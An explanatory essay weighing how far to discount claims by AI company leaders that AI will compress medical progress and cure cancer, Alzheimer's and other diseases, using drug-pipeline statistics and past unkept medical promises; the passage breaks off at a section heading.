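# How much to discount promises that AI will compress science and cure disease

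## What is being promised, and what it means to discount it

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, began marketing its shares before a stock market listing. In a video for investors its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026) reported the remark in *Can AI cure cancer?*, along with a reply from Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, who called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years.

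The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the other two best-known AI developers, have made promises similar to Amodei's. The stakes are high, since cancer and heart disease alone cause about two in five deaths in the United States. Investors, health ministers and anyone weighing the dangers of AI against its benefits have to decide how much to believe. Discounting a promise means expecting less than was promised when making a decision. Doing that sensibly requires knowing what the speaker promised, and the promises differ a good deal, even when they come from the same person.

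### The promises, their dates and their conditions

Amodei's fullest statement is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published on his website in October 2024. In it, he guessed that AI could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century".

Those 5 to 10 years start when what Amodei calls powerful AI arrives, not in October 2024. He defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He assumed for the sake of argument that such a system would come reasonably soon, and thought it could appear as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He was describing a world "if everything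 goes right", and he warned that his list of medical advances would almost certainly prove wrong in the details. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the earlier essay as the dream of a civilization "where the risks had been addressed". The original promise therefore depends on two large conditions, that powerful AI exists and that it has not gone badly wrong.

A year after the essay, Amodei repeated the idea on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. According to *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said that if AI could work alongside top scientists, medicine might move ten times faster and fit the century's progress into 5 to 10 years. He said AI might then help find cures for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and even double the human lifespan. The prediction is still conditional, though the condition is vaguer than in the essay.

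In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". The 5–10 years now start on the day of writing. The promise still uses the word "could", which a person can honestly say of something with a 5% chance or a 90% chance.

Anthropic filed for its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October (Associated Press, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The filing included a letter from the company's seven founders. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) highlights the letter's central medical sentence, in which the founders expect AI to speed up biology and medicine profoundly, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. Constantin reports that elsewhere in the letter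 they write that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach". Neither sentence gives a date. In the video two weeks later, Amodei gave a date, replaced "potentially" with "will", and added mental illness to the list. He still said "I think", and he qualified his next sentence, about an "age of miracles", with "if we do this right".

In the 2024 essay, Amodei invited readers to imagine all his medical advances arriving in 7 to 12 years, which he said would fit "an aggressive AI timeline". Counting from October 2024, that means late 2031 to late 2036. The "less than a decade" in the 2026 video ends in November 2036, so the dates agree, but the timeline presented as an aggressive case in 2024 is now a plain forecast.

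A charitable explanation is that Amodei dropped the condition because he thinks the world has nearly met it. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. An investor watching a short clip cannot tell whether this is why he dropped it. In the same essay, he also asked AI companies to slow down, which would delay more capable systems if they listened.

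The change of audience matters too. In 2024 Amodei said he seldom talked about benefits because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists, and because it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one already owns. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, by Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, reports that early in 2026 he rejected a proposal from one of Anthropic's directors for a charm offensive about benefits such as drug discovery. By November he was making the medical case to people deciding whether to buy the stock, and using it to argue for the company's approach to safety. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) transcribes the next line of the clip, in which Amodei predicts that the company that "gets the risks right" will also have society's "license to operate". A share sale is a motive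 to exaggerate, but it is not much evidence that he doesn't believe what he said, since he had said most of it two years earlier to readers who could not buy the shares.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins, made his best-known version of this promise on *60 Minutes* in April 2025. He said that AI could maybe help cure all disease one day. When the interviewer asked whether he meant the end of disease, Hassabis answered that this was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". In May 2026 he again said "one day", which may be a retreat or just looser phrasing. He has therefore given only one deadline, a tentative one in response to the interviewer's wording.

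Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has avoided deadlines. At the White House launch of Stargate, a very large programme of data centres, in January 2025, he predicted that AI would lead to diseases being cured at an unprecedented rate. That September, in a blog post titled *Abundant Intelligence*, he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power AI could perhaps figure out how to cure cancer. That much computing power requires electricity and chips, and both audiences included the people who would have to permit or pay for them. The blog post also says only that AI might figure out a cure, which would still have to be tested on patients.

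### What happens to a claim on its way to the reader

One headline strengthened Amodei's one-sentence claim and two weakened it, so retelling does not always inflate a claim. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) turned a remark from a 42-minute video into a promise of elimination. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, weakened the claim, and EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) weakened it further. None of the headlines mentioned the condition about powerful AI, although EconoTimes included it in the body of the article.

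Repeating a promise can also drop its qualifiers. Amodei's September phrase was "most major diseases". Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, kept "major" in the headline, but the summary under it describes AI helping to cure "most diseases", which is a much larger claim. There are a few dozen major diseases, while most diseases, counted individually, are rare genetic disorders. Medicine recognizes about 7,000 of these disorders, and nearly all lack an approved treatment.

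Ranges are reduced to single figures in the same way. Fifty to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years covers anything from a fivefold speed-up (50 years in 10) to a twentyfold one (100 years in 5). Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* has just one pair of round numbers in its title, and most people will meet the idea in that form. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* distorts Hassabis's claim more. It has him speaking of the possibility of cures for all illnesses "within the next decade", without his "maybe" or "or so".

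A discount that suits a headline is usually too large for the statement the headline is based on. Someone who hears "AI will eliminate cancer by 2036" and discounts it heavily may be discounting a journalist's words rather than the original statement.

### Cure, treat, solve, within reach

Whether a promise is to cure, treat or prevent disease matters as much as its date. A cure gets rid of the disease so that it stays away after treatment stops, as modern antiviral pills do for hepatitis C in two or three months. Treatment can do much less. HIV drugs suppress the virus only while the patient keeps taking them, and the average cancer drug, as Amodei himself points out, adds a few months of life. Prevention protects people who are still well but doesn't help those already ill.

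Amodei's 2024 essay carefully made a separate forecast for each disease. For cancer, he wrote that reductions of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible", with some rare and difficult cancers remaining. He expected Alzheimer's to be prevented, but warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He grouped heart disease with various other ailments for which he forecast improved treatment. Most mental illness could "probably be cured", he wrote, adding that he was no expert in psychiatric disease. EconoTimes compared these aims with the video and found that Amodei had combined all four into one outcome. The difference matters most for Alzheimer's, because a preventive drug in 2035 would make the essay's forecast correct while millions of people would still be living with the disease.

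Making diseases "relics of the past" takes more than a cure, because people have to receive it. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, but the last natural case occurred in 1977. The image seems to come from a line in the 2024 essay, where Amodei hoped that disease would one day sound to today's children "the way scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague sounds to us". That standard is less demanding than it looks, because doctors still see scurvy and plague every year but know how to treat them.

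"Solve" has no medical meaning. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Hassabis founded, has the mission of solving all disease, and no clinical trial could show whether it had succeeded. "Within reach" is an even weaker claim, because it describes where researchers stand and can be true for decades without one patient getting better. The wording of a promise can also change over time. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and his wife Priscilla Chan, a paediatrician, write in *An update from our founders* that their philanthropy began with the goal of helping scientists "cure or prevent all diseases this century", and that with AI this may now be possible much sooner. Their 2016 wording also included "manage", and managing every disease is a far easier target than curing or preventing every one.

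### How a drug reaches patients

Most of the promised cures would have to be drugs, vaccines or similar products, which take many steps to reach patients. Researchers begin with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, then adjust the molecule until it is potent, stable and absorbable. Next they test it in cells and animals, mainly to find out whether it is poisonous.

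Human trials follow in three phases. Phase I gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn about safety and dose. Phase II gives it to up to a few hundred patients and produces the first real evidence on whether it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or the existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits everything to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration.

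The table shows the usual time, cost and success rate for each step. The times and costs, and the success rates before human trials, come from Steven Paul and colleagues' model of the industry's pipeline in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). The success rates from Phase I onward come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, which counted the outcomes of thousands of drug programmes in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021).

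| Step | Usual time | Cost per project | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| From target to finished molecule | 4.5 years | $14 million | 51% |
| Animal and laboratory safety tests | 1 year | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase I | 1.5 years | $15 million | 52% |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | $40 million | 29% |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | $150 million | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 years | $40 million | 91% |

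Multiplying the last four percentages (0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91) gives a drug entering Phase I about an 8% chance of reaching the market. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports the same 8% success rate and a twelve-year development time as the baseline that the head of Novartis hopes AI will improve. Fewer than 3 in 100 projects succeed, counting from the choice of a target.

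Drug projects fail most often in Phase II. Until then, researchers have only indirect evidence that acting on their target will help patients. About seven in ten projects that reach Phase II end there, because the drug doesn't help enough or the company stops for another reason. Failures at all stages also add to the cost of each approved drug. A project that succeeded at every step would cost about $260 million, but companies also have to pay for the ones that fail. Paul and colleagues put the spending per approved drug at roughly $870 million, or $1.8 billion after allowing for the money investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

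These figures are averages, and drugs for the diseases in Amodei's video fail more often. In the trade group's count, the chance that a drug entering Phase I would be approved was 5.3% for cancer, 5.9% for neurology (the field that includes Alzheimer's), 4.8% for heart and circulatory disease and 7.3% for psychiatry, compared with 24% for blood disorders other than cancer.

The time estimates disagree more than the success rates do. The steps in the table add up to 13.5 years, while Shrivastav gives 10 to 12 years for the whole cycle. The trade group found that the part from Phase I to approval alone took 10.5 years on average, against 8 in Paul and colleagues' model. A drug that entered Phase I on the day Anthropic released the video would reach the market in late 2034 on the shorter estimate, in time for the video's deadline, but in the spring of 2037 on the longer one, which is too late.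 A project that was only choosing its target that day would miss the deadline on either estimate. Keeping the promise would therefore require drugs that are already well along in development, or a much faster route than the ordinary one, and it would take a great many such drugs for diseases to become relics.

### What a discount is

People can discount a promise's probability, its date or its size, and those who call a forecast "hype" rarely specify which they mean. When Lauterbach says "impossible", he discounts the probability by 100%, but only for a ten-year deadline. He might answer differently for thirty years. Another sceptic might accept every cure on Amodei's list but move the date to 2070. That delay would make little difference to a healthy 25-year-old, but for a patient who already has a diagnosis it would be effectively the same as no cure.

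Discounting the size of a promise means expecting a smaller benefit than the one promised. For example, Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. If that continues with no help from AI, the rate will be 18% lower after ten years. The promised 95% fall in ten years would require the rate to drop by about 26% every year. A result between those figures could be a medical triumph and still fall far short of the promise. The compressed century would not obviously deliver 95% either, because 50 to 100 years of progress at 2% a year would lower the rate by 64% to 87%. Reaching 95% would require either a faster trend than the present one or progress that does more than speed it up.

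The probability is easier to think about in two parts. The discount on capability covers the chance that AI of the promised power does not arrive on time. The discount on translation covers the chance that it does arrive and treatments for patients still don't follow on time, because the biology is too hard, the trials take too long or the drugs fail. In symbols:

P(promise kept) = P(powerful AI by the date) × P(cures in time, given powerful AI)

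Suppose there is a 50% chance of powerful AI by some date and, if it comes, a 20% chance that most diseases are cured within the following ten years. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%, so a person who had taken the promise as certain should discount it by 90%. That figure combines a 50% discount on capability and an 80% discount on translation by multiplying what is left after each, rather than adding the discounts.

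In this example, dropping the condition halves the probability of a claim that sounds almost the same. Amodei's 2024 essay asked readers to assume powerful AI, so they apply only the discount on translation and end up at 20%. The 2026 video gave viewers no such condition, so they have to apply both discounts, which leaves 10%.

The deadline also matters. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2030, the 10% refers to cures by the end of 2040. The video's decade ends in November 2036, less than six years after that arrival, so the 20% would have to be lower, perhaps much lower.

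People who disagree can put in their own numbers and see which factor they disagree on. Someone convinced that powerful AI is already here sets the first factor to 100% and gets 20%, which is still a discount of four fifths. Someone who thinks cures follow automatically from intelligence sets the second to 100% and gets 50%. The factors are not perfectly separate, because AI far beyond Amodei's threshold might also shorten trials or pick better targets, which would raise the second number too. But they depend mostly on different evidence. A model's proof of a famous theorem is evidence of progress in capability, but evidence of progress in translation has to come from Phase II trials.

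## The case for a small discount

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is more careful than the investor video, and much of it is about what intelligence can't do. Amodei rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days, because somebody still has to build the equipment and run the experiments. He also rejects the opposite idea, that human institutions and a shortage of data limit science so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, though he takes this worry seriously and credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising it. He then tries to work out where biology falls between the two.

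### An AI that runs the laboratory

Many biologists doubt that AI will change their field much, and Amodei, who used to work in biology, grants that they have had reasons. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have been moving into biology for thirty years and have done well there, but they have not brought the transformation people hoped for. The usual explanation is that computers can improve how data is analysed, but not its quantity or quality.

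Amodei answers that this is true of a tool for analysing data, but that his powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job. It would choose a question, design an experiment, have a laboratory robot or a human technician carry it out, study the result and design the next experiment. It would also invent better instruments if the existing ones gave poor data. He compares it to a principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs a laboratory and tells the graduate students what to do.

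Sam Altman instead imagines a human professor with a thousand AI graduate students, in a clip that Bloomberg used in *Why AI Hasn't Cured Anything...Yet, According to Jennifer Doudna* (2026). This arrangement would probably be slower, since one professor can only read and approve so much.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty shares the hope but thinks faster experiments and better measurements have to come first. Biologists cannot reliably predict even whether a common bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene, so they have to try it. McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months on a failing project before finding that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To find the problem, a robot running that experiment would have had to detect an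 oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

Amodei could accept all this and reply that finding faster methods is the sort of work he expects AI to do. McCarty himself calls it a chicken-and-egg problem. They disagree mainly about how much AI can do before the laboratories improve, which matters a lot if everything promised has to happen within ten years.

### Where more intelligence helps

In economics, "marginal returns" are what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence the same way and ask how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

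He names five things that can run short, as the planes do in his example:

- **Time.** Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have more theories than their accelerators can test, and cleverer physicists would still need a bigger accelerator.
- **Predictability.** In a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power lets people forecast only slightly further ahead.
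- **Human limits.** Laws, habits and fears slow things down. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, however clever its designer.

In biology he expects trouble mostly from time, data and complexity, with human limits coming in later, at the clinical trials.

He expects all of these obstacles except the laws of physics to weaken over the years. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. Progress would then start slowly and speed up. He applies the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence helps less once something else is in short supply.

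Waiting for experiments limits how much faster thinking can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes five years, with three spent on thinking, analysis and writing and two on waiting for cells and mice. A researcher who does the first part a hundred times faster finishes it in 11 days, but the project still takes just over two years. That is about two and a half times as fast, well short of ten. To reach ten, the AI would have to use fewer experiments, find quicker ones or run many projects at once. Amodei relies mostly on the last.

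### From a few discoveries to a tenfold rate

The next step is a claim about the history of biology. Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. Most of his examples are tools that work on many problems:

- CRISPR, which lets scientists edit a chosen gene in a living cell
- mRNA vaccines, which carry instructions for the body to make a harmless piece of a virus and which scientists can quickly rewrite for a new one
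- CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take out a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer
- optogenetics, which makes nerve cells fire in response to light
- better microscopes and cheaper DNA sequencing

Sequencing shows why one tool can matter so much. McCarty reports that the cost of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, which saves money for every laboratory that reads DNA.

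Amodei believes that scientists would make such discoveries at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers. One reason is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Another is that many of the discoveries came later than they could have. He notes that scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He also argues that money did not make the difference, because many successful projects were small and poorly funded.

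The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s biologists had only noticed some odd repeated stretches of bacterial DNA, and they didn't prove that these were part of an immune system until an experiment published in 2007. Some of the 25 years therefore went to lab work, including that experiment, which a cleverer scientist might have done sooner but would still have needed to do.

Amodei also thinks that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them at the same time. He suspects that someone could make hundreds of them by connecting facts biologists already know. Ten major discoveries a year for 5 to 10 years makes 50 to 100, which would take 50 to 100 years at the present rate.

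That arithmetic assumes the rest of biology keeps up. If major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at today's pace, the overall speed-up is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, still just inside Amodei's range, but five years would bring only about 27. He avoids this problem by arguing that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries.

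He also considers whether AI could speed up progress even more. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average speed. The length of the period matters because some experiments have to follow one another, and each takes a minimum time. Ten years leaves room for several rounds of failure and correction, while one year would require almost everything to work the first time.

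Engineers would call this the difference between latency and throughput. In medicine, latency is the time one treatment takes to go from idea to patient, and throughput is the number of treatments completed per year. A million AI researchers could raise throughput greatly by working on thousands of treatments at once, even if no single treatment arrived much sooner. Amodei's compressed century depends mostly on higher throughput, but latency must also be short enough for treatments to reach patients within the decade. He argues separately that trials go much faster when a drug works very well. He adds that medicines, unlike nuclear power, generally get used once they exist.

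The argument is also attractive because Amodei asks people what human scientists would achieve by themselves in the next 100 years, rather than what a superhuman mind might invent. Plenty of people who laugh at a cure for most cancers by 2036 would find one by 2120 quite believable, so Amodei only has to persuade them that it will come sooner.

### What AlphaFold did

Demis Hassabis argues from a past success, AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a Nobel Prize. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists used to find each shape by experiment, which took months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that decades of this work had produced structures for 35% of human proteins,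 and many of those structures covered only a fragment of the protein.

Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid chain alone had been an open problem for fifty years. An average protein could fold in something like 10^300 ways, far too many for any computer to try. Calculating the shape from physics did not work well either. Researchers had begun to look elsewhere by around 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, an article on how machine learning succeeded at the problem, as it became clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy without an advance on the scale of quantum computing.

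*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained on protein structures that biologists had already found. To predict a new structure, AlphaFold compares the protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, they tend to change together during evolution, so amino acids that vary together are probably close together. The network uses these patterns to make a first guess at the shape, then refines the guess by running it through itself several times. The team also had a trained network predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and used them with the real structures to train a better version.

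DeepMind entered AlphaFold in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

DeepMind then spent about a year predicting the shapes of all 200 million known proteins and put them in a free database. In *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), a public discussion at the Royal Society, Hassabis said that more than 3 million researchers had used it. He contrasted this with a laboratory method such as CRISPR, which he thought might take ten years to become a standard tool.

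### From protein shapes to simulated drugs

Hassabis thinks protein folding belongs to a large family of problems that today's methods can solve. If it were a special case, success with proteins would be little evidence about drugs. In a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika, published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), he gave three tests for whether a problem belongs to this family. It must have a vast number of possible answers, there must be enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn which answers are plausible, and there must be a clear measure of success to guide the search. The board game Go and protein folding both pass all three.

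Drug design easily passes the test of size. Hassabis puts the number of possible compounds at 10^50, while his colleague Max Jaderberg, in Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, says at least 10^40. Either number is far too large for trial and error. The measure of success is more complicated than for proteins, because a drug must attach to its target, leave other proteins alone, reach the right part of the body and not poison the patient.

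Hassabis admits that AlphaFold covers only part of drug design, which he says will need "half a dozen more breakthroughs of that magnitude" (quoted on Dubach's blog). DeepMind has already extended the system from single proteins to pairs of molecules, such as a protein and a possible drug. Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug company, is building other systems to predict whether a compound is toxic and how the body absorbs and eliminates it.

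If these systems work, Hassabis expects the benefits to spread quickly from one disease to another. Once AlphaFold was accurate enough, DeepMind could run it on all proteins instead of solving them one family at a time. Hassabis thinks a complete set of drug-design models could similarly be applied to nearly any disease, according to Summify's *DeepMind’s Insane AI Breakthroughs With CEO Demis Hassabis*, a summary of an interview. This is why he talks about all disease, unlike most drug companies, which talk about one at a time.

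Demis Hassabis believes that moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*. The figure applies to finding a drug and does not cover testing it in people.

Vince Hankes of Thrive Capital, the investment firm that led a $600 million funding round for Isomorphic, told Fortune (2026) that nobody would want to fly in an aeroplane designed by hand, yet people still design all their drugs that way. The comparison works only if a simulated cell can become as reliable as a simulated wing. Hassabis has wanted to build such a "virtual cell" for more than twenty years. He would start with a single chain of reactions and then try a yeast cell. Scientists would explore ideas on the computer and check the results in the laboratory. Paul Nurse, the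 Nobel Prize-winning biologist who has discussed the idea with him for decades, told the Royal Society audience: "We haven't got very far, but we will do soon."

Amodei also cites AlphaFold, as a proof of principle from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". But Hassabis's argument can succeed even if Amodei's powerful AI is late. Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that he expects AI with all the abilities of the human mind within a few years, but for drug discovery he needs a set of specialised tools. He told Manyika that for the next decade or so human experts would supply the hypotheses, while AI made those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. Someone who applies a large discount on capability to Amodei's promise should therefore apply a smaller one to Hassabis's.

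### Experts who expected too little

Jennifer Doudna shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, the first example on Amodei's list, and she is much less hopeful than he is. In June 2026 she told Bloomberg, in *Why AI Hasn't Cured Anything...Yet, According to Jennifer Doudna*, that her group was not seeing chatbots innovate. "Biology's hard, that's all," she said. She did not think scientists could simulate their way to understanding the human body or avoid certain kinds of testing. But she expected AI to make discovery more efficient if it had more and better data to learn from.

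Optimists usually reply to remarks like hers that experts have repeatedly underestimated AI. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top player. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016. AlphaFold surprised specialists too. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*, a paper on herpesvirus proteins, says that an early version "rocked" the field in 2018. The 2020 version was far better. More recently, AI has begun to prove famous unsolved theorems, which is one of the abilities Amodei used to define powerful AI in 2024.

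This record is a good reason to doubt Doudna's remark about chatbots, because an expert's sense of what AI cannot do comes from the systems she has tried, and those go out of date within months. Her sense of how complicated the body is comes from decades of biology, and a new model doesn't make it outdated. AlphaFold is the optimists' best example because it surprised people about biology as well as about computers, but it had about 150,000 solved structures to learn from and a right answer to aim at. Anyone can use "experts have been wrong before" against any doubt about AI, including the correct ones. The record is a reason for a smaller discount, but it isn't enough to work out how small the discount should be.

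Amodei has said that the public no longer finds the promise convincing. In a long message posted on X on 15 August 2026, part of which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring, and most people think it is deceptive". He thought an advertising campaign would not help: "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, adds that he mentioned "early glimmers" of results in biology and vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. He made the investor video less than three months later.

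### What has to be true

With no cured disease to point to yet, the case for a small discount depends on its premises. For Amodei's compressed century to happen, all of these have to hold, at least roughly:

1. AI that fits his definition arrives soon, and no disaster or loss of control stops the work.
2. It can do a biologist's whole job by directing robots and people, including noticing when something goes wrong at the bench.
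3. A few broad discoveries drive most progress in biology, and new treatments follow from them.
4. A shortage of talent is the main thing holding those discoveries back, and experiments, data and money would not become the main limit before the rate had risen tenfold.
5. Most of the discoveries are independent of one another, and laboratories can expand enough to pursue them at the same time.
6. Very effective drugs can get from start to finish in about a year, and researchers need only a few tries to find them.
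7. Another 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress would be enough to defeat the diseases in question.

Hassabis's argument does not need an AI that can run a laboratory. It needs these instead:

1. The unsolved parts of drug design resemble protein folding, with enough data to learn from and a clear measure of success.
2. Researchers achieve the half-dozen further breakthroughs in time.
3. Drugs that look good in a simulation also work in patients.

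## The case for a large discount: how earlier promises turned out

Nobody can check most of these premises yet, so people who favour a large discount look at earlier promises instead. Presidents, government institutes, companies and eminent scientists have promised to transform medicine before, and many of their deadlines have passed. People who favour a large discount treat those promises as a reference class, a set of past cases to compare the new one with, and calculate the base rate, the share that came true. If it is low, a new promise of the same kind starts out improbable, and the person making it has to explain why this time is different.

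### Ending death from cancer by 2015

In February 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, the surgeon who ran the US National Cancer Institute, announced that the institute would eliminate "suffering and death" from cancer by 2015. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003), his advisory board spent the question time after his speech on research grants and didn't discuss the goal.

He chose his words about as carefully as Amodei did in 2024. In *2015*, an interview for the institute's newsletter (Miller, 2003), he explained that he did not mean curing cancer. He said doctors would eliminate some cancers and turn the others into chronic conditions like diabetes, but he did not expect anyone to eliminate cancer altogether "in the foreseeable future".

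His reasoning will also sound familiar. He told The Cancer Letter that progress in understanding cancer "almost mimics Moore's Law", the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip. He asked Miller's readers to imagine a penny that doubles every day. It is worth 64 cents after a week, but over $5 million by day 30. He thought cancer research was already past the slow first two weeks.

His evidence was the number of published papers on cancer, which had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million, doubling roughly every nine years. At that rate, the total would have been about two and a half times as large by 2015, far less growth than in the penny example. The number of papers also doesn't measure how many patients survive.

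Von Eschenbach also named artificial intelligence among his new tools, and said it had already helped to find signs of early ovarian cancer in patterns of blood proteins. The researchers who developed the test had reported in *The Lancet* in 2002 that their program caught all 50 cancers in a trial set. In 2004 Keith Baggerly and two other statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas reanalysed the data and found patterns that seemed to come from how the laboratory had processed the samples. The test never came into routine use.

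About 557,000 Americans died of cancer in 2003 and about 596,000 in 2015. Because the population grew and aged over that period, the age-adjusted death rate is a fairer measure. It fell 17%, from 190 to 159 per 100,000, continuing a decline that began in the early 1990s. A good part of that decline came from people giving up smoking.

The deadline was less than 13 years away, too soon for most drugs that were not already in development. Von Eschenbach pointed to 100 cancer drugs in Phase III at the end of 2002, but he admitted that regulators approved only a handful a year. Researchers also kept finding that cancer was more varied than they had thought, and that tumours evolve resistance to drugs that work at first.

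Others had set deadlines before him. According to The Cancer Letter, Congress passed resolutions in 1970 calling for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. In the 1980s the institute set out to halve cancer mortality by 2000, but it stopped mentioning the goal well before then. The American Cancer Society, a charity, later aimed to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. Its own researchers reported a fall of 26%, so discounting that promise by half would have been about right.

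The week von Eschenbach announced the 2015 goal, Robert Cook-Deegan, a historian of science at Duke University, told The Cancer Letter that ending all suffering from cancer seemed to require eliminating cancer, whatever the wording. Of promises to eliminate cancer in general, he said, "Been there, haven't done that." He feared the 2015 goal would invite "regret in 2016".

### Forecasts from the human genome

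On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome, the full sequence of human DNA. He said it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years, the first treatments perhaps five years later, and a complete transformation of medicine in perhaps another 15 or 20 years.

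Nicholas Wade revisited these forecasts in a June 2010 *New York Times* article, *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*. One of his examples was a study of heart disease by Nina Paynter and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They tested whether 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to the disease could predict which of 19,000 women would develop it over 12 years. The variants did not help predict the disease, and asking the women about their family history worked better.

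The cause was mostly biological. Many geneticists had hoped that a few common variants would explain much of the risk of each common disease. Instead they found hundreds or thousands of variants with tiny effects, most of which don't suggest an obvious drug. Even when researchers know which gene causes a disease, they have to find a treatment and test it. Doctors have understood the mutation behind sickle cell disease since the 1950s, but regulators didn't approve a gene-editing treatment for it until late 2023.

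Some of the benefits did arrive, but late. In the 2000s geneticists found that people born with a broken copy of the PCSK9 gene have very low cholesterol and little heart disease. Drug companies developed drugs that copy this effect, and the first came to market in 2015. Collins wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that people overestimate the effects of new technology in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. His forecasts give us more reason to expect a long delay than to assign a low probability. His last forecast is so loosely worded that its deadline could fall anywhere from 2015 to 2035.

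### Watson and the radiologists

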